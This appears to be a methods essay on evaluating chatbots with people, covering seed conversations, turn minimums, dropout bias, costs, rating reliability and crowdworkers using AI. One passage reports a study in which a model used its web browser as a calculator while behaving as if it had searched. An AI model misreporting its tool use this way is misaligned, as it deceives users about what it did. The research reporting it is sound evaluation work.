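In the Reddit stubs, the moderator had not yet spoken, so each bot's first message was its own. Many other seeds include earlier replies on the model's side. Suppose a seed contains a greyhound owner's complaint about howling and a chatbot's advice to leave the radio on. A model that would have replied with a question about how long the dog is alone now has to continue from that advice instead.

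In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such replies. They took five long role-playing conversations between real users and a chatbot character and rewrote the character's replies in two ways, one vivid and responsive, the other generic and repetitive. They kept the users' messages and the events of the story the same. Four models continued both versions from 20 points in each conversation, and a language model scored every new reply from 1 to 5.

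| Model | After good replies | After poor replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 |

Every model's replies scored lower after a poor history, by an average of 0.33 points. Claude and Gemini swapped ranks, although a lead of 0.01 after the poor history is effectively a tie. More importantly, DeepSeek lost 0.57 points and GPT-5.1 only 0.10, so a researcher who chose badly written seeds would find a much larger gap between these two models than one who chose good seeds.

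A seed can also change the judge's standards. Zhu and colleagues kept the new replies fixed and swapped the histories shown to the judge. The same reply scored 0.16 lower on average after a good history, probably because the judge compared it with that history. This partly hid the damage that poor histories had done to the models' writing. Human evaluators might react the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

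Good seed conversations can also inflate a model's scores. *RMTBench* found higher scores when preset replies replaced the models' own. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests models that use software functions during a conversation, warns that a history of correct function calls may make later scores too high, because a model can copy the calls' style and learn which call should follow which.

### Starting from real logs

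Logs contain problems that real people brought to a chatbot, in their own words. Williams and colleagues used them to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, and they removed identifying details. They cut each conversation after a random user message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about using a tool.

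Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

Williams and colleagues also checked how much of the error came from using another model's conversation histories. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 and others that users had held with GPT-5.4. Rates of misbehaviour in the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the test system and the real product. An older model's replies may therefore be a tolerable starting point for testing its close successor, at least for counting misbehaviour, but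 it is less clear that they would suit a model with a very different style.

Another advantage of real logs over invented seeds is that models are less likely to recognise them as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of those continued from real logs as evaluations, compared with 5.4% for ordinary use and at least 98.9% for standard tests of coding, mathematics and safety.

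Few outsiders have access to such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were off by less than a factor of three on average. But the seeds were dated. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to longer tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

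Researchers can also choose logs because the conversation has already gone wrong. Anthropic selected conversations in which users had talked about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and had its models take over from older versions of Claude. Some of the older replies, which the new model received as its own, had been inappropriate. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. In Anthropic's other multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, the figures were 86%, 78% and 56%. The two tests used different conversations, so the inherited replies may not explain why the gaps between models were wider in the takeover test. Anthropic points out that the takeover test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how well it would have handled the conversation from the start.

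Removing the earlier turns avoids the inherited replies but also loses much of the information about what the user wanted. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had models answer the last message of 180 conversations with and without the earlier turns. The two answers differed materially in an estimated 44.7% of cases, and answers based on the full conversation scored 0.49 points higher on a 0–4 scale for satisfying the request. Replacing the earlier turns with a summary of up to 160 words helped, but almost a third of the answers still differed materially from those based on the full conversation.

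These four studies all used language models as judges, whereas *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used people. GPT-5, Kimi-K2.5 and other models wrote a possible next turn at every point of existing natural conversations, and labellers judged each turn's style, content and reasonableness. The labellers gave the highest marks to reworded versions of what the human speaker had said and the lowest to random replies, so they could at least tell very good replies from very bad ones.

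No one answers the new model's reply in any of these studies, so they are closer to static evaluation than to Cho and colleagues' live arguments. A recruit could continue a stranger's log, but would have to guess what the stranger wanted. Researchers could instead invite users to reopen their own old conversations and continue them with a new model. The users would then be discussing real problems of their own, although the new model would still have to continue from the old model's replies.

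## How many turns should come before the survey?

In a live evaluation, researchers have to decide how long a participant must talk to the chatbot before judging it. Many set a turn minimum, the number of turns required before the survey opens. BotEval, an open-source toolkit for live evaluation, lets researchers hide the survey pane until the participant has talked to the bot for a set number of turns. The separate conversation pane can already contain a seed conversation.

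Cho and colleagues demonstrated their tool, BotEval, with a study of moderator bots in which the survey opened after three turns. To turn this live task into a static one for collecting reader ratings, they replaced the Reddit openings with finished conversations, reworded the questions in the third person and set the required number of turns to zero, so the survey opened at once.

### Whose turns?

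Studies of current language models still set a minimum number of turns. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), people sent each message to two models at once, and the options for comparing the models became available only after three turns. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots change each other's opinions, required participants to send at least five messages and keep the discussion going for ten minutes.

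These numbers are hard to compare because studies count turns differently.

| Study | Turns required | Whose turns | Chatbot replies before the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | At least 3 | Apparently the participant's | 3 or more |
| Cho and colleagues | Exactly 3 | Each speaker's | 3 |
| Smith and colleagues | Exactly 6 | Each speaker's | 6 |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | 14 to 28 | Both speakers' together | 7 to 14 |
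| Ji and colleagues | At least 10 | The participant's | About 10 or more |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | At least 5, and 10 minutes | The participant's | About 5 or more |
| Petrova and colleagues | At least 3 | Unclear | Probably 3 or more from each model |

Meena's minimum of 14 turns was less strict than Ji's 10, because it required only about seven messages from the participant. What counts as a turn also affects how to read the median conversation length of six turns that Petrova and colleagues report. If that median and their minimum of three both count only the participant's messages, at least half the participants wrote at least twice as many messages as required. If the median counts both sides' messages and the minimum counts only the participant's, the typical participant stopped as soon as the survey opened.

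The table also mixes minimums with fixed lengths. Unlike a fixed length, a minimum lets people continue if they want to, so the researchers also learn how long each person stayed. Ghandeharioun's participants could close the chat and rate it after three turns. They averaged 5.43 responses per conversation, and individual averages ranged from 3.00 to 10.58.

### What a minimum buys

A longer conversation gives a fault more chances to appear. If a chatbot makes a certain kind of mistake in a share p of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that a participant sees at least one such mistake in n replies is

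P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.10, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 27% after three replies, 47% after six and 65% after ten. For short conversations, these figures are too high for some faults that can only appear later, such as forgetting something the user said eight messages earlier. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their short conversations can't show whether a model keeps a consistent character or gets worse over a long dialogue.

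Raters can learn more from three turns when the conversation starts from a seed. Smith and colleagues found that the first reply after a fixed "Hi!" may be little more than a greeting. The moderation bots, by contrast, had to respond to an angry Reddit user in their first message.

A minimum also makes conditions more comparable. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the control group did not talk to a chatbot but had to reflect on the topic for at least ten minutes and write a note, so both groups had time to reconsider their opinions. Adiwardana and colleagues collected a judgement of every reply, so requiring at least seven replies in each of 100 conversations also guaranteed them enough data, with at least 700 labelled replies per chatbot.

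A minimum number of turns also seems to prevent only some careless work. Ji and colleagues displayed a counter, blocked workers from moving on before ten messages, and warned them not to trade "Hi" with the chatbot ten times or answer everything with "wow". Even so, between 30% and 44% of the workers in each run failed a quality check of whether they rated a deliberately broken chatbot lower than the others. Those who failed had spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed, so a minimum time would not have caught them either.

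The workers wrote more than people had in ConvAI2, an earlier chatbot competition. The median message had eight words among workers who passed the check, six among those who failed and four in ConvAI2. Ji and colleagues credit their quality control for the longer conversations. But even the workers who failed wrote more than the ConvAI2 participants, so removing them can't be the whole explanation. The instructions and the minimum may have helped, though nobody ran the same study without them.

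### What it costs

Requiring a minimum number of turns can make people keep typing after they have run out of things to say. Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, warn that paid users may do only what they must to get paid, which makes the conversation unnatural. A flat payment per conversation gives them more reason to do as little as possible, because every extra message lowers their hourly pay. BotEval lets researchers pay bonuses for conversations that take longer.

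Padding may be a bigger problem with current models, because they often give a complete answer straight away. A language model classified 71.5% of Petrova and colleagues' conversations as requests for information. Suppose Nora asks how long she can leave her greyhound alone, and the first reply tells her everything she wanted to know. With a minimum of three turns, she has to write two more messages. She may ask a useful follow-up question, or she may write "thanks" and "ok" and get two pointless replies. These come at the end of the conversation, and Smith's results suggest that people may give the end extra weight in their overall rating, so padding could lower the score of a model that answered well. None of the studies in the table tested this.

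A high minimum number of turns also tires workers. Ji's workers each held six conversations, with at least 60 messages in total. This took around 40 minutes, at an average of about 6.7 minutes per conversation. The researchers shuffled the order of the chatbots, so the same one did not always come last, when workers were most tired. They did not check whether ratings became less careful towards the end.

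Researchers can check what participants write instead of asking them to write more. Petrova and colleagues used a small language model to detect one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort, and to advise participants on how to improve. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), participants had a preliminary chat that ended only when they had provided enough information.

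A similar check could open the survey once a participant had, for example, asked a follow-up question or corrected the chatbot. Nora could then finish early if she had a real exchange in two messages. But participants might get stuck talking to a dull chatbot that gives them nothing to follow up on, and the check's effect on ratings is untested.

### The people who gave up

Some people leave before the survey opens, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their 100 best-rated and 100 worst-rated conversations and found that people talked longer in the better-rated ones. Many participants left after writing something negative, and they also tended to leave when the chatbot's replies had little to do with what they had said.

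The organisers of DSTC9, a dialogue research competition, put 11 chatbots online for unpaid visitors. They collected 4,651 conversations but evaluated only the 2,960 with at least four turns, where a turn is one message from each side. The 1,691 excluded conversations (36%) averaged 1.9 turns. Some of these visitors may have clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity and would have left any chatbot, but others may have left because the chatbot was bad. Mehri and colleagues do not report how many of each chatbot's conversations were excluded.

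A filter like this can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 100 people start talking to each of two models, and those who leave early would have rated their model 2.0 if asked.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave early | 30, who would give 2.0 | 10, who would give 2.0 |
| People who stay | 70, who give 4.0 | 90, who give 3.8 |
| Average among those who stay | **4.0** | 3.8 |
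| Average among everyone | 3.40 | **3.62** |

The average among everyone is

full average = p × e + (1 − p) × s

where p is the share who leave early, e is the rating they would have given and s is the average rating from those who stay. For model A, this is 0.30 × 2.0 + 0.70 × 4.0 = 3.40. Model A wins after the filter because it drove away the people who disliked it.

If everything else in the example stays the same, model A's lead disappears once it loses more than 19 people. The result also depends on how the missing people would have rated the models. If the early leavers of both models would have given the same average rating, B is better overall whenever that rating is below 3.1. If researchers know only that the missing ratings would have been between 1 and 5, the full average could be anywhere from 3.10 to 4.30 for A and from 3.52 to 3.92 for B, so the data would not show which model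 was better.

Some indirect evidence suggests that DSTC9's filter did not cause a large reversal. Mehri and colleagues give the average number of turns for each chatbot, and these figures appear to include the people who left early. Their mean is 9.0, which matches the average over all 4,651 conversations, while the 2,960 longer ones averaged 13.0. The chatbots with longer conversations also received better ratings in the filtered set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. A chatbot that pleased a few visitors but drove most of the others away should have stood out with high ratings and a short average conversation.

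A minimum number of turns can keep unhappy users in the sample if they are paid, whereas a filter on volunteers can remove them. If all 30 unhappy users of model A stay for the money, they may write some padding, but they will also give their ratings of 2.0, and model B will correctly win. Crowdworkers can still abandon the task before giving a rating, so researchers should report how many people started and finished with each model.

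Quality checks can also remove people who are unhappy with the chatbot. *Beyond One-Way Influence* excluded participants whose messages averaged fewer than 40 characters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that people used more words in conversations they rated highly, so a rule like this could remove people because the chatbot bored them. The group sizes reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* imply that it lost 4 of 88 people from one chatbot group and 7 of 89 from the other, too few to matter much. Ji's check is safer in this respect because it tests whether people can tell a broken chatbot from a working one, however little they write.

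### How to count them

The most direct remedy is to show a short survey to anyone who tries to leave. A single question would be enough. Ghandeharioun's platform came close to this by letting people stop and rate the chatbot at any point after the third turn. Many early leavers will ignore the question, but even a partial response can settle the comparison. Suppose half of the early leavers in the example answer, with an average of 2.0. For model A to tie, the other half would have to average 4.2, which seems unlikely because it is higher than the rating from the people who stayed.

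Researchers can also treat leaving early as a result in its own right, which requires no answers from anyone. In the example, 30% of people leave model A and 10% leave model B. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratings from those who stayed are less informative. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.16 and could easily be luck. The departures would therefore provide clearer evidence than the survey.

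This measure can mislead because people also leave when they have what they came for. If Nora gets a good answer and closes the window after one message, she looks the same in the data as someone who gave up. Researchers could ask people why they left or have readers look at the last few messages. An early departure is easier to interpret as a bad sign in casual chat, where there is no question to answer.

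Survival analysis can show when people leave as well as how many. The estimated share still talking after turn t is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for i = 1 to t

where nᵢ is the number of people still talking at turn i and dᵢ is the number who then leave. If 20 of 100 people leave after the first turn and 10 of the remaining 80 leave after the second, S(2) = 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. The method can also handle people who reach the maximum length, as some may have done with Meena's limit of 28 turns. They count as having stayed at least that long, and nobody has to guess when they would have left. Deriu and colleagues used survival analysis to study how soon readers recognised a chatbot as a machine. Using it for departures from live chats would be a new application of their idea.

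Rating each reply captures some scores from people who leave early. But pooling all the ratings gives these people too little weight, because they rate fewer replies. Suppose the early leavers in the example rate two replies each, the others rate seven, and everyone gives each reply the same score they would give the whole conversation. The pooled average is 3.78 for model A and 3.74 for model B, so A still scores higher. The 30 people who left A make up 30% of its users but supply only 11% of its ratings. Averaging each person's ratings first, then averaging across people, gives the correct figures of 3.40 for A and 3.62 for B.

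Rating every reply also interrupts the conversation and may affect the final score. Smith and colleagues collected both kinds of rating on one screen and noted that this might have made the ratings agree more. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made their up and down votes optional, which is less disruptive, but people who vote may differ from those who don't.

Longer conversations may get better ratings because people stay with good chatbots, or because people warm to a chatbot as they get used to it. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning people at random to a survey after 3, 6 or 12 messages. The groups should be alike at the start, so a difference in their ratings would show the effect of length.

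Deriu and colleagues varied how much of each conversation readers saw because they didn't know in advance how many exchanges it would take to recognise each chatbot. They had also tried letting readers decide when they were sure, but the readers behaved too erratically.

Live participants will probably quit more often if they have to write 12 messages rather than three. If researchers compare only those who finished, they reintroduce the selection effect. To avoid this, they would need to keep everyone in their assigned group and count those who left. None of the studies in the table assigned lengths at random, so there is little evidence for preferring three turns to six or ten in general. A pilot study with a few lengths could show when the ranking of the models stops changing and how many people have left by then.

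## What do live and static ratings cost, and how reliable are they?

Most of the money in human evaluation pays for people's time. A live evaluator chats and then fills in a survey, while a reader reads and fills in the same survey. If w is the pay per minute, c the minutes of chat and s the minutes spent on the survey, one live rating costs

live = w(c + s)

A conversation that k readers rate costs

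static = w[c/m + k(r + s)]

where r is the reading time and m is the number of times researchers use the transcript. The term c/m is there because somebody had to hold the conversation in the first place.

Cho and colleagues paid $1.50 for each conversation with a moderator bot, or about $18 an hour, which implies five minutes of work. In the study by Ji and colleagues, workers who passed the quality check took about 6.5 minutes per conversation. The table below uses $18 an hour and 6.5 minutes. It assumes that workers spend 5 of those minutes chatting and 1.5 on the survey, and that a reader needs 1.5 minutes to read the transcript.

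| Arrangement | Paid minutes | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Live, rated by the participant | 6.5 | $1.95 |
| Existing transcript, one reader | 3 | $0.90 |
| Existing transcript, three readers | 9 | $2.70 |
| New transcript, one reader | 8 | $2.40 |
| New transcript, three readers | 14 | $4.20 |

Reading an existing transcript costs less than half as much as live rating if one reader is enough. It saves nothing for a new model, because somebody has to chat with the model first and could add a rating for another 45 cents. With one reader, static evaluation is cheaper only when r < c(1 − 1/m), which is impossible if researchers use each transcript once (m = 1).

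Static rating saves money by reusing transcripts. Suppose a team has 100 transcripts from each of ten old chatbots and wants to compare them with a new one. Testing all eleven live would cost $2,145. Holding 100 new conversations and having one reader rate all 1,100 would cost $1,140. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) reuses transcripts more heavily, with 18 separate rating tasks on the same 400 conversations, at about $20 an hour. Few participants would complete that many tasks after a live chat.

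The pay rate can affect the cost of a study more than the rating method does. Ji and colleagues paid workers $0.99 for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes, or about $1.50 an hour. A complete run cost no more than $250, or $25 per model. At $18 an hour, it would have cost about $3,000. In a more recent live study, *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (2025), workers received $5 per 20 minutes and each talked to two chatbots. If the two conversations took the full 20 minutes, each rating cost $2.50.

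Raters may also be less attentive when reading a dialogue than when chatting. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) compares students who talked to chatbots with crowdworkers who judged dialogues, and suggests that people find conversing much more compelling than evaluating.

### Hosting, waiting and changing models

A static study needs little more than a web form, but a live study needs a working chatbot throughout. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, kept a chatbot running for six days while 1,500 people talked to it. Cho and colleagues, in their paper on BotEval, recommend running the model as a separate service, usually on graphics processors for faster replies. Amazon Mechanical Turk also requires a secure web connection.

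Researchers should pay participants for the time they spend waiting for replies. If a chatbot takes 10 seconds over each of ten replies, the delay adds 50 cents to the $1.95 cost of the conversation. If it takes a minute over each, the delay adds $3. Slow replies may also lower the ratings, which would then partly measure response speed.

A provider can update a commercial model during a live study, so that early and late participants rate different systems under the same name. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, note that every major provider released new models between the study's data collection in summer 2025 and the end of its analysis. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, avoided this problem by using dated versions of six models.

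Researchers should also test all the models over the same period. Cho and colleagues ran all their moderator bots at once, so that differences between weeks couldn't favour one of them. Old transcripts avoid these problems because they never change, but they can't show how a model's current version behaves.

### Each conversation happens only once

When several people read the same transcript, researchers can calculate how much they agree. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) used three workers for each judgement and obtained an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.436, compared with 0.327 for an older dataset. In 8% of tasks, three workers were not enough to settle the answer, so the researchers had to pay for more.

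Live ratings can't be checked by comparing different raters' scores for the same conversation, since each conversation has only one participant. A second person who gives the same chatbot a different score may have had a different conversation, so the disagreement doesn't show that either was careless. The reliability of a model comparison depends on whether the average scores stay the same when new people hold new conversations.

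Adding more readers doesn't replace collecting more conversations. Cho and colleagues obtained smaller standard errors from readers than from participants, partly because four readers rated each conversation. But if a conversation went unusually well by chance, all four ratings will reflect that, and an analysis that treats them as ratings of four separate conversations will make the result look too certain.

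### The same experiment, twice

Ji and colleagues ran a complete live evaluation twice with the same design. Every worker talked to five of the ten chatbot versions and one deliberately broken chatbot, in random order and without knowing which was which. After at least ten messages, workers rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "The chatbot stays on topic," on sliders from 0 to 100.

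The broken chatbot picked random replies from its training dialogues and replaced some of the words with words from other dialogues. When asked how it was, it answered "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." Ji and colleagues used a statistical test to compare each worker's ratings of this chatbot and of the others, and discarded all of a worker's ratings if the difference was not significant (p ≥ 0.05). This removed 30.5% of workers in the first run, 44% in the second and 31% in the run with prescribed topics.

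This check doesn't require workers to agree with one another or with an expert, and it catches people who give everything a high score. But it can remove honest workers who thought all six chatbots were terrible, which was a defensible opinion of some of these models. It can also pass careless workers, because someone who gave each conversation a random overall score would still put the broken chatbot last one time in six.

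Ji and colleagues then standardised the remaining scores:

z = (x − x̄) / s

Here x is a rating, x̄ is the average of all that worker's ratings and s is their standard deviation. If a generous worker averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 80 becomes 1. If a strict worker averages 30 with a standard deviation of 20, a rating of 50 also becomes 1. Researchers can standardise ratings this way only because each worker rated several chatbots. With one conversation per person, they couldn't tell a harsh rater from a bad chatbot. Standardising made little difference to Cho and colleagues' results, however.

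The ten versions' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. Scores for most individual qualities were also highly repeatable, although those for how robotic the chatbot seemed correlated at only 0.646. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of versions for a significant difference at p < 0.05. The results matched between runs for 82% of the 45 pairs and changed for about eight.

The gap between the six best versions and the other four inflates this correlation, as it did in the comparison of free and prescribed topics. Among the six best alone, the correlation is about 0.82. Results will probably be less stable when a team compares two good models.

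The formula from the comparison of participants and readers, r(n) = B / (B + v/n), can be used to estimate roughly how much each conversation added to reliability. The runs had about 95 usable conversations per version on average, so a correlation of 0.969 implies that v is about three times B. Two single ratings of the same chatbot would correlate at only about 0.25, but averages over 20 conversations would correlate at 0.87.

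### ConvAI2's volunteers

ConvAI2 discarded only one of its two live rounds, though Ji and colleagues, who presented their method as an answer to such competitions, describe it as having discarded its live results. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that in the discarded round, unpaid volunteers talked to the chatbots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. One person typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate such conversations from good ones, so they ignored the whole round.

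The organizers kept the live round on Mechanical Turk, and that round decided the winner. Paid workers held 100 short conversations with each chatbot and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. Lost in Conversation won with 3.11, ahead of Hugging Face with 2.68. A statistical correction for generous and strict raters left the order unchanged.

Because Hugging Face had won on the automatic measures, Dinan and colleagues checked the result by rereading a random sample of conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Both readers gave lower scores than the participants had but also preferred Lost in Conversation. Their comments suggested that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions.

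Payment may have helped, but the two rounds also recruited different people and reached them in different ways. Ji's results show that payment doesn't guarantee careful work. ConvAI2's volunteer round mainly lacked a check like the broken chatbot, which might have let the organisers salvage some of the data.

### Repeatable ratings can still be wrong

Ratings can be repeatable and still be biased. If one group of people rates a chatbot higher for long replies, a second group will probably do the same. Ji's two runs used the same survey, platform and quality check, so any bias these introduced could have appeared in both.

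Morabito and colleagues demonstrated one such bias. They assigned each of 162 participants one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Participants first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one, and then worked with it on an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms.

People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who had read an unflattering one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not disappear. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on the description. GPT-5 scored the work, and in a check on a subset, its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as closely as the raters' scores agreed with each other.

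Two teams could therefore get the same inflated ratings if both introduced a chatbot as the company's most advanced model. Evaluators should get the same neutral description of every model, or no description at all. Morabito and colleagues also found that impressions improved most among people who said the model had exceeded their expectations. This is weaker evidence of bias, because people who say a model exceeded their expectations are already rating it.

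### How many conversations are enough?

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If different people rate each of two models, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / d²

where n is the number of conversations per model, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the true difference between the averages. The constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 1, which is typical of the 5-point ratings that Smith and colleagues collected, the formula gives these figures:

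| True difference on a 1–5 scale | Conversations per model | Cost for two models at $1.95 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | $62 |
| 0.5 | 63 | $246 |
| 0.3 | 175 | $683 |
| 0.2 | 392 | $1,529 |

If a quality check removes 30% of the participants, a study must start with 250 conversations per model to detect a difference of 0.3, and the cost rises to $975. Cho and colleagues had about 36 live conversations per bot. With σ = 1, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.66 or more, so they could easily have missed small differences between the GPT-4 moderators.

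Fewer conversations are needed if each person talks to both models, in random order. If people's ratings of the two models correlate at 0.5, 88 people and 176 conversations are enough to detect a difference of 0.3, compared with 350 conversations when a separate group rates each model. More complicated designs may need a simulation to find the sample size. Morabito and colleagues ran a pilot with 18 people, then simulated the full experiment repeatedly to find how many people would give them an 80% chance of detecting the effects they expected.

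A study that uses cheaper ratings can still cost more, because it may need more of them. In Cho's study, readers saw smaller differences between the moderator bots than participants had reported. If readers saw a difference of 0.15 where participants saw 0.3, with the same spread of scores, researchers would need about 700 transcripts per model instead of 175 conversations. Even if the transcripts already existed and only one reader rated each, the ratings would cost about $630 per model, compared with $341 for live ratings.

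### When crowdworkers use a chatbot

These calculations assume that a person did the work. In a live study, a worker can paste the chatbot's messages into ChatGPT and paste its replies back, so the researchers pay for a conversation between two models. In a static study, a worker can ask a language model to rate the transcript.

How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025. They looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Some people may have reported using AI because they were clicking at random, but researchers would want to discard those answers too.

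Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured the problem more directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, only 1% of all the submissions involved it. The 5% of users who used it most made 64% of those submissions. The true rate could be higher because the histories exclude other chatbots, or lower because people who use ChatGPT every week are not typical of all workers.

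If a share a of the ratings is written by AI and unrelated to the model being judged, the measured difference between models shrinks from d to (1 − a)d, and the study needs 1/(1 − a)² times as many ratings to detect it. That is 2% more ratings when a is 1%, 18% more when it is 8%, and 38 times as many when it is 83.7%. The damage could be worse if the AI-written ratings consistently favor one model's style, because a larger sample wouldn't remove that bias.

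Live studies leave more evidence of AI use because participants have to write. Morabito and colleagues hid a button and some keywords on the page where software could find them but people couldn't, then searched the conversations for the keywords. They also reviewed every submission by hand and replaced ten participants.

A reader who only clicks on ratings leaves much less to examine. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

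Static studies often screen raters by their timing and written comments. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 161 people rated answers to requests for advice. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, excluded anyone who spent under 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens, and ran an AI detector on the comments. The timing rule catches people who don't read, but it may miss those who consult a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

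Many researchers still look for unusually fast work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and 28 of the 44 mentioned speed as a sign of it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

Blocking paste doesn't reliably stop participants from using AI. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. In a live evaluation, it would also stop people from pasting in an email or code they wanted help with. Recording paste events is less disruptive, but it misses some AI agents that operate a web browser. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Claude entered text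 without triggering paste or ordinary keyboard events, although the missing keystrokes were a clue.

Ji's broken chatbot would probably not catch these workers either, because a current language model could easily recognise the chatbot's scrambled replies and rate them lower than the others. A worker who copied the model's ratings would therefore pass.

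## How realistic is a conversation with a recruited evaluator?

A crowdworker who writes every message personally may still be talking to the chatbot only for the pay. Nora needs advice that will stop her greyhound howling, but a recruit playing her part can accept useless advice because no neighbours will complain to the recruit if it fails.

Evaluators also differ in who picks the topic, how long they talk and how much the researchers can control.

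| Evaluator | Reason for talking | Topic | Length | What researchers control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworker | Pay | Chosen or assigned | Often a required minimum | Topic, length, model and survey |
| Unpaid volunteer | Curiosity, boredom or a wish to help | Usually the volunteer's own | As long as interest lasts | Mainly the model |
| Trained judge | A job or an assignment | Usually assigned | As instructed | Nearly everything, including how to rate |
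| User of a deployed product | A need, or amusement | The user's own | Until the user stops | Sometimes the model |

An assigned topic lets researchers give every model the same test, but it takes away the evaluator's own reason for asking. The trained judges in *LLM-Rubric*, for example, knew how to rate a conversation about cloud software but had no software problem of their own to solve.

### Volunteers from Facebook

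Mehri and colleagues spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements to recruit English-speaking adults for the interactive track of DSTC9, a dialogue competition. The visitors were unpaid, talked to one of 11 chatbots, and left when they liked. One visitor, who ran a construction company, told the bot they were chatting because office work could be boring.

Crowdworkers, not the visitors, decided the ranking. Three of them read each conversation afterwards and rated their overall impression from 1 to 5. The track therefore collected conversations live but judged them as fixed transcripts. Visitors had also left 2,776 likes and dislikes on the bots' replies, and the organisers passed these on to the developers.

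The advertising cost about 84 cents for each of the 2,960 conversations long enough to count. Paying three readers $18 an hour, the rate used in the earlier cost estimates, would add about $2.70 per conversation.

A separate static track used 100 fixed contexts from a collection of conversations between people. Each competing model wrote one reply to every context, and three crowdworkers rated each reply.

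| | Static track | Interactive track |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 33 | 11 |
| What readers rated | One reply | A whole conversation |
| Lowest and highest average | 3.88 and 4.28 | 3.60 and 4.15 |
| Standard deviation of the averages | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude from the wider spread that interactive evaluation tests a system more thoroughly. The baselines don't explain the spread, since the other nine systems still ranged from 3.69 to 4.15. But different sets of systems competed in the two tracks, and readers had more to judge in a whole conversation than in one reply. Because readers did the rating in both tracks, the comparison also doesn't measure how the visitors would have rated their conversations.

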